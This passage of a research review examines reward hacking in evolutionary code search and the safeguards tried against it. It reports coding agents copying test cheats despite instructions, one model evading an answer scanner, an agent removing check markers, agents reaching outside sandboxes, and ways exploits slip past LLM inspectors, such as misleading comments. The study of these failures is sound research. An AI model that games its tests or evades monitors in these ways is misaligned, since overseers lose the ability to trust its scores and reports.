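A candidate that uses no exploit can also score above its true ability by luck. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents and tests each once, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 80 draws from a bell curve is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will look about 7 points better than it is. This example is also invented, but a standard deviation of about 3 points is realistic for an agent that solves a quarter of its tasks and is tested on 200. On 60 tasks, the standard deviation would be 5.6 points, and the best of 80 would look nearly 14 points too good.

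An agent with a lucky score is also selected as a parent more often, but its children do not inherit the inflated score. If an agent with a true score of 0.30 scores 0.37 by chance and takes the place of the exploiting agent, it starts with a 17% chance of selection. After it has four children, which all score 0.30, the family makes up 36% of the archive and provides 33% of the parents. The family with the exploit was the same size and provided 80%.

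Retesting the winner corrects for a lucky first score, because nobody selected the second score for being high. It does not correct for an exploit that works every time. For example, the search had scored the cache policies on a small part of RULER, and they still scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, which has far more tasks. New tasks of the same kind would not have helped either, because the fault was in the evaluator.

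Luck seems to have played a larger part than exploits in another project by Kramár and colleagues, reported in January 2026. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. A single run tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an existing type called an attention probe. On the test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for the last design they selected. The gain was real but smaller than they had expected from the search score.

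They believe that a large early improvement in the search score came from "climbing randomness". A probe's training starts from random values, which depend on a seed, and some seeds happen to suit the metric better than others. The team then trained each design with several seeds during evaluation to reduce this noise. A separate comparison suggests that a lucky seed helped little. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies with different seeds and chose the one that did best on validation data. Choosing this copy over the median one lowered the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, while the difference between the best design and a simple linear probe was 3.9 points.

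Noise is probably only part of the explanation. The test data were deliberately unlike the validation data, and the search score left out two kinds of error that the test included: missed attacks among jailbreak prompts and false alarms on very long harmless prompts.

| Error on test data | Attention probe | Early AlphaEvolve design | Final AlphaEvolve design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long attack prompts missed | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
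| Jailbreaks missed (not in the search score) | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts (not in the search score) | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The search fixed the attention probe's worst weakness, but both errors left out of the score got worse. These designs were not exploits in any ordinary sense, and retesting them on the search score would not have revealed the increase in those errors. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking metrics that the search does not optimise, and trying short runs before long ones.

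### Exploits that the model can read in the archive

So far, an exploit has passed only from parent to child or moved between islands as a finished program. But systems like AlphaEvolve also include archive programs other than the parent in the prompt, three to five of them in the cache-eviction searches. The model could therefore copy an exploit from one of these programs into a lineage that had none.

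*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a November preprint, offers some evidence of how readily exploits spread between agents. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

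Those two figures are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and they probably overstate the effect of seeing the cheat. They appear to come from teams whose records contained the members' own work, and a problem that led one agent to cheat may well have led its teammates to cheat anyway. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this difficulty:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
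|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large for all three. The 44% is probably so high because of a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

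A high score in an archive resembles the "accepted" label because it marks code that the evaluator has approved. But agents also copied cheats without this approval. When Vaid removed the labels but left the sentence about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated. An archive that bars an exploit from becoming a parent but still shows it in prompts might therefore spread it.

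However, none of the experiments used an evolutionary archive, so applying the results to one is an inference, and the percentages are not inheritance rates. Vaid's agents wrote their own code and could ignore the record, whereas a child program starts with its parent's exploit and keeps it unless the model removes it. The faulty test also left no honest way to pass. In most program searches, an honest edit can raise the score, which may make copying an exploit less attractive. But a search prompts the model to raise the score and may not include a rule against exploits.

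The cheating also carried over less when agents no longer had the code or the earlier conversation. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Searches that start a new session for each modification would therefore spread an exploit mainly through the code they show the agent.

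Ishibashi and colleagues ran an evolutionary search in which only some coding agents could read a database of earlier attempts. With gpt-5.2-codex, a reviewing agent flagged 16.6% of programs as exploits when the coding agents had this access and 7.8% when they did not. This fits the idea that exploits spread through examples, but each figure is an average of only two runs. The database may also not have contained the flagged exploits, since the search was meant to store only programs that passed the review. With the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the reviewer flagged nothing in either setting. A better test would plant the same exploit in many archives, hide it from the prompts in half of them, and count how many exploit-free lineages acquire it.

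## Safeguards that have been tried

An exploit does lasting damage only if the task definition leaves room for it, the evaluator rewards it, the archive admits it, and nobody notices it before choosing the final result. Researchers have tried safeguards at each of these points. But they have rarely run the same search with and without a safeguard, so for most safeguards there is no estimate of how many exploits they prevent.

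### Before the run: critique agents

An AlphaEvolve search can run for days and make thousands of model calls, so a loophole discovered late can waste a lot of computation. The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built for mathematicians therefore includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the whole setup for known kinds of reward hacking before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve team listed these in the agent's prompt, based on earlier experience. Users can also run the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and inspect the resulting scores and pictures. If the parcel depot used such an agent, it might flag that the file of right answers is in the folder where the parcel program runs.

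Bäuerle and colleagues consider the critique effective against common hacks, but report that hacks still often emerged once the search was running. They give no figures for either observation and did not compare critiqued setups with uncritiqued ones.

A critique agent of this kind works from a list of known tricks, so it can miss tricks that nobody has seen before. It also examines only the starting program, which does nothing odd, and not the thousands of variations that the search tries later.

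Users may also create new gaps between the score and the goal when they revise a score to give the search more guidance. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search made little progress because the score hardly changed until a solution was complete, so the mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit for cutting most of the edges. But the mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A search with partial credit can become very good at the easier problem. The team suggested a high penalty for each uncut edge, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

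### On the evaluator: hiding and separating the checks

Zhang and colleagues hid their checking functions so that the model could not read the code and plan around it. The size of the benefit is unknown, and one agent still removed the markers the functions relied on.

Hiding the evaluator's code also doesn't prevent exploits that arise by chance. The search that evolved a radio in 2002 had no access to the evaluator's design, and the scores alone were enough to guide it to the exploit. Hiding the code can also make legitimate solutions fail on unstated requirements, as with the SWE-bench tests that import a function called get_annotation.

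*Evo-Bench* instead keeps the search separate from the scorers and the final test. Each of nine language models has up to 20 evaluations in which to improve a very simple harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The editing model works with 160 validation tasks, and its final harness is tested on 448 held-out tasks. It may read the expected answers but cannot write to the scorers, and further controls restrict what it can pass on to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

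Each evaluation runs on a read-only copy of the harness, in a fresh workspace, with the answers and scoring information removed from the task. Copying expected answers into the harness would raise the validation score but not the final score, because the final score uses different, held-out tasks whose results are not returned during the search.

Web access needs a different control because some tasks involve searching the web, and their answers may be online. A scanner checks the output of the web and shell tools for signs of benchmark datasets and answer keys. An attempt with a confirmed match scores zero. An unsuccessful search for the answers carries no penalty.

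A model could get past such a scanner by paraphrasing or encoding what it found, so the benchmark's developers also had a language model audit the complete logs of every run. The audit showed that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. The developers scored the affected attempts as zero, and the model's corrected score of 41.4 put it in fifth place.

The case is good evidence that pattern matching alone is not enough, but weaker evidence of how well the controls work overall. A model that hid its cheating better than MiniMax M3 would look honest, and the paper does not report how many attempts were affected, how often the audit is wrong, or what happens without the controls.

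Some exploits need nothing so elaborate. Counting the tokens that a cache policy kept would have exposed the policies that discarded none.

### Predicting which flaws of a judge will be exploited

An LLM judge is harder to repair, because nobody can list all the text that might mislead it. ACES and Rainbow Teaming changed their evaluators after exploits had appeared. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tried to predict exploits in advance. The paper studied reinforcement learning, which has no archive and repeatedly adjusts one model's weights to raise the probability of answers the judge accepts.

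A small model with 1.5 billion parameters answered mathematics problems, and a judge compared each answer with the correct one. Judges like these sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or just the words "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured two rates before training: how often the model produced the pattern, p, and how often the judge accepted it, f. Since each training step used 256 answers, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step was

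256 · p · f.

A pattern's exposure is the product p · f, its share of the answers times the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose one pattern makes up 4% of the answers and the judge accepts it 20% of the time, while another makes up 0.3% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first earns about 2.0 rewards per step and the second about 0.7. The model should therefore learn the first one sooner, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

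Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the model produced most often came first in only two.

A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Ordinary answers almost never look like "{", so a standard accuracy test hardly measures this weakness.

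Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens after a repair by repeating four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern. Before training, they recorded predictions of which pattern would be exploited first, and these were correct in three of the four runs. In two of these 300-step runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, and another pattern took its place only 10 and 20 steps later. Repairing one flaw in a judge may therefore gain very little time if the judge has others.

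These results may not apply elsewhere. The model hardly ever produced the patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually overtook it.

In the main runs, a pattern appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded answers before it took hold, but in an archive, a single exploit with a very high score can become the parent selected most often. The product p · f is probably still a reasonable guide to which exploit will enter an archive first, but nobody has tested this, and the product covers only the patterns that someone thought to audit.

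### On admission: a second agent inspects each program

Ishibashi and colleagues put a safeguard between the evaluator and the archive in their search system, Vesper. A separate agent reads the code of each scored program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags cannot become parents. This agent always uses gpt-5.1-codex-mini, which is much cheaper than gpt-5.2-codex, the stronger of the two models that wrote programs.

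The circle-packing search ran with and without the inspector, twice in each setting and always with 40 million tokens. In some settings, the coding agents could read a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the best valid score from the two runs and the average number of programs per run.

| Model that writes programs | Database of attempts | Best score, inspector on | Best score, inspector off | Programs, on | Programs, off |
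|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |

With gpt-5.2-codex, the best valid score was the same with and without inspection in one setting, and lower with inspection in the other. The table therefore does not support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that inspection improved this model's results. The model's inspected runs also produced about a quarter fewer programs for the same number of tokens.

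The smaller model did worse with the inspector on, although the inspector flagged none of its programs. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the tokens spent on inspection. That explanation looks weak, because these runs lost only 3% and 8% of their programs. With two runs per setting, the difference could easily be due to chance.

For the runs without an inspector, every score above 3 was discarded afterwards. The 26 circles must fit into a square of area 1 without overlapping, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1, and the sum of the radii therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must come from an exploit or a bug. This rule takes almost no work to apply, and here it gave results at least as good as those from the inspector. But few problems have a known limit so close to the best valid scores, and the rule would miss a program that let its circles overlap slightly and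 scored 2.65.

The inspector's error rates are unknown. In the four inspected runs with gpt-5.2-codex, it flagged about 236 programs. The best scores among the rest were ordinary, so it apparently admitted no program with an impossible score. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report checking whether any flagged programs were legitimate or whether any admitted programs used smaller exploits.

Even an inspector with a low miss rate may not protect the search, because a top-scoring exploit becomes a parent so often that one can be enough to mislead it. One setting averaged 26 flagged programs per run. If a search produces 26 exploits and the inspector misses each independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%. At a miss rate of 1%, it is 23%.

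False alarms also do harm, and they probably affect mostly the unusual programs that an archive is supposed to protect. An inspector could mistake the depot's lookup program for one that reads stored answers, because it opens a file and reads the right street from it.

### What happens when the search starts to fool the inspector

Once an inspector decides which programs may become parents, the search optimises against the inspector too. It favours only high-scoring programs that pass inspection, including exploits that the inspector misses.

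The exposure calculation shows which exploits are likely to get past the inspector. Suppose a run produces 338 programs, and take some invented rates. A crude exploit appears in 6% of the programs, and the inspector misses it 1% of the time. A subtle one appears in 0.5%, and the inspector misses it 60% of the time. On average, 0.2 crude exploits and 1.0 subtle ones enter the archive. The subtle exploit then becomes more common because the children of programs that contain it inherit it, and it is just as hard to recognise in them.

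A program's comments can also mislead the inspector, as they can any LLM judge. For example, a comment might describe a file of stored answers as the official route table. No one has measured how an inspector's miss rate changes over a long archive search. The runs by Ishibashi and colleagues are a poor test of this because they were short and the problem was fairly easy for the stronger model.

A second inspector, built on a different model and used only after the run, would show how much the search has come to favor programs that the first inspector wrongly passes. This has probably happened if the second inspector flags many more programs from late in the search than from early on.

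### After the run: held-out and transfer tests

Held-out tests mainly detect gains that come from luck or from changes that fit only the tasks used in the search. *Evo-Bench* reports scores on both the search tasks and the held-out tasks for the final harnesses of three lower-scoring models.

| Model that edited the harness | Validation score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 |
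| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 |

The benchmark's developers randomly split tasks of similar difficulty between the two sets, so the sets should be about equally hard. The drops of 3.5 to 7.2 points are therefore probably due mostly to luck and overfitting. Some of the improvement remained on the held-out tasks, where the initial harness scored only 29.7.

As the cache policies showed, testing on new tasks cannot reveal a fault in the evaluator if the same evaluator also scores the tasks used in the search. In *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.7-Plus judges the answers to any task in either set that needs a language model as judge, so a harness that led to answers this judge overrates would score well on both sets.

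Transfer tests, such as Zhang and colleagues' move from SWE-bench to Polyglot, can change the evaluator as well as the tasks. A gain that carries over to a new evaluator is therefore unlikely to come from an exploit of the first one. A poor transfer result is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have come from an exploit or from a real improvement that suits only one kind of task or model.

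A good overall result can also hide a large loss in one area. In one *Evo-Bench* run, Qwen3.7-Max edited a harness for GLM-5.2. The overall held-out score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, mainly because of gains on search tasks, but the score on general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, or 17 fewer successes out of 64. The run was not repeated, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

### Lineage records and human review

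An archive that records every change lets people trace how a suspicious candidate arose and return to a version that predates the problem. Zhang and colleagues used such a record to discover that the markers had been removed, in a lineage with only two edits.

Reading every change is practical only for short runs. At an assumed ten minutes per change, a run with 80 changes takes about 13 hours to review, and one with 20,000 takes more than a year and a half of full-time work. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Their mathematicians mostly looked at score graphs and at pictures of the constructions the programs produced. Pictures work well for geometric goals, because problems such as overlapping spheres are easy to see, but there is no equally simple picture of a coding agent's harness.

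Reviewers can save time by reading only the lineage of the candidate they intend to use. This should catch an exploit in that candidate if they understand the code, but not one that misdirected the search in other parts of the archive.

If researchers find an exploit in a program, they can use the lineage record to identify that program's descendants. The model may also have copied the exploit from other programs in its prompts, and researchers could trace those copies only if the record listed every program in each prompt.

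None of the studies measures how many exploits reviewers miss. The published cases come from reviews that succeeded, so they cannot answer that question.

### Sandboxes and time limits

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents and self-modifications in isolated sandboxes, with strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could change their own code but not the host system. These restrictions protect other systems from faulty code and stop a runaway process from using up resources.

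Sandboxing does not make a score valid. The agent that removed the markers stayed inside its sandbox and edited a file it was allowed to edit. A sandbox would also not block a cache policy that skips its last step.

Vesper gives each coding agent its own working copy of the repository, mainly to keep parallel agents from overwriting each other's files. Each copy includes evaluation code, so this isolation does not by itself protect the scoring.

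Sandboxes can fail at their own job too: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems while under evaluation.

### Control and creativity

Many of these safeguards limit what a search can try or keep. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search has safety problems of its own, because people run it to get results they did not foresee, and it is unclear whether they can control this creativity without losing what makes it useful.

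In the depot example, a rule that every program must use postcodes would prevent some odd behaviour but also exclude the lookup program. A looser rule would keep the lookup program but might also allow the one with the stored answers.

Some safeguards restrict creativity more than others. Moving the answer file to another machine doesn't restrict legitimate programs, however unusual they are, but an inspector that treats unfamiliar code as suspect does. When both are possible, it therefore makes sense to protect the evaluator first and limit the candidates only where that is not enough. Dharna and colleagues similarly think that the same tendency to find surprising solutions can help science if people define objectives well, verify results strictly and use their own judgement.

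In their position paper *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Sheth and colleagues argue that systems which keep generating new behaviour are hard to predict, control and keep aligned with human intentions. If they are right, a safety test at the start is not enough, because the system will keep changing after it passes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could amplify a flaw that the benchmark does not measure, and could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand.

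### Safety as a selection criterion

A task score can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose three of the depot's 100 test parcels contain lithium batteries and must go to chute 8, whose van is licensed to carry them. A change that sorts five more ordinary parcels correctly but sends all three battery parcels to the wrong chute raises the score by two.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines safety losses in agents that change through their own experience by updating their model, memory, tools or workflow. It reports that some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, while others introduced security weaknesses through tools they created and reused. Agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were also affected. An archive that selects on task scores alone would not reject such agents for being unsafe, though the study is not specifically about archives.

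Zhang and colleagues propose including safety in what the search selects for, so that agents might discover better safeguards just as they discovered better editing tools. A result in *Evo-Bench* hints that this can happen. The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol developed began to remove login credentials from text and block the sending of emails meant to remain drafts, presumably because some of the general tasks rewarded such caution.

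The main objection is that the search can exploit a safety score like any other score. The experiment on invented tool use was a small attempt to select for a safety property, and the agent with the perfect score had removed the markers. Safety scores may be especially vulnerable, because many safety goals have no exact test and would need an LLM judge. Even an exact test can be too narrow. The depot's test set has only three battery parcels, so a program could memorise their labels.

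SelfSearch selects agents without using a score. This removes the incentive to game a score, but it also means that nothing in the search rejects an agent that has become unsafe.

The objection means only that a safety measure loses some of its value as an independent check once the search selects on it. With two separate sets of battery parcels, the depot could use one for selection and keep the other for a final test. Programs that had only memorised labels would fail that test, but an error in the rule for recognising battery parcels would affect both sets.

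Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest, though they did not build or test one. This would prevent the system from removing the safeguard, but the fixed part would still need a sound way to recognise unsafe behaviour.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critique agent before the run | Known loopholes in the task definition | User reports only; hacks still emerged; no rate |
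| Hidden checking code | Edits planned around the checks | More hacking when the code was visible, but no counts; one agent removed the markers anyway |
| Scorers outside the writable area | Changes to scores or scoring code | No comparison without the control |
| Scanner and audit of full logs | Retrieval and concealment of benchmark answers | The audit found one model of nine that evaded the scanner; error rates unknown |
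| Prediction of judge exploits | Flaws of an LLM judge | Correct first exploit in 12 of 12 main runs with exploitation; reinforcement learning only |
| Inspector before admission | Exploits that become parents | No gain in best valid score over two runs per setting; error rates unknown |
| Held-out tests | Luck and overfitting | Scores 3.5 to 7.2 points lower for three harnesses; cannot detect a fault in a shared evaluator |
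| Transfer tests | Gains tied to one benchmark or evaluator | Score on Polyglot about doubled for the agent evolved on SWE-bench |
| Lineage records and human review | Exploits that look like normal high scores | Exposed the removed markers; miss rate unknown |
| Sandboxes and time limits | Damage to other systems and runaway processes | No measured effect; do not make a score valid |
| Safety in the selection criteria | Safety losses that a task score does not show | One small experiment, in which the top-scoring agent had hacked the measure |
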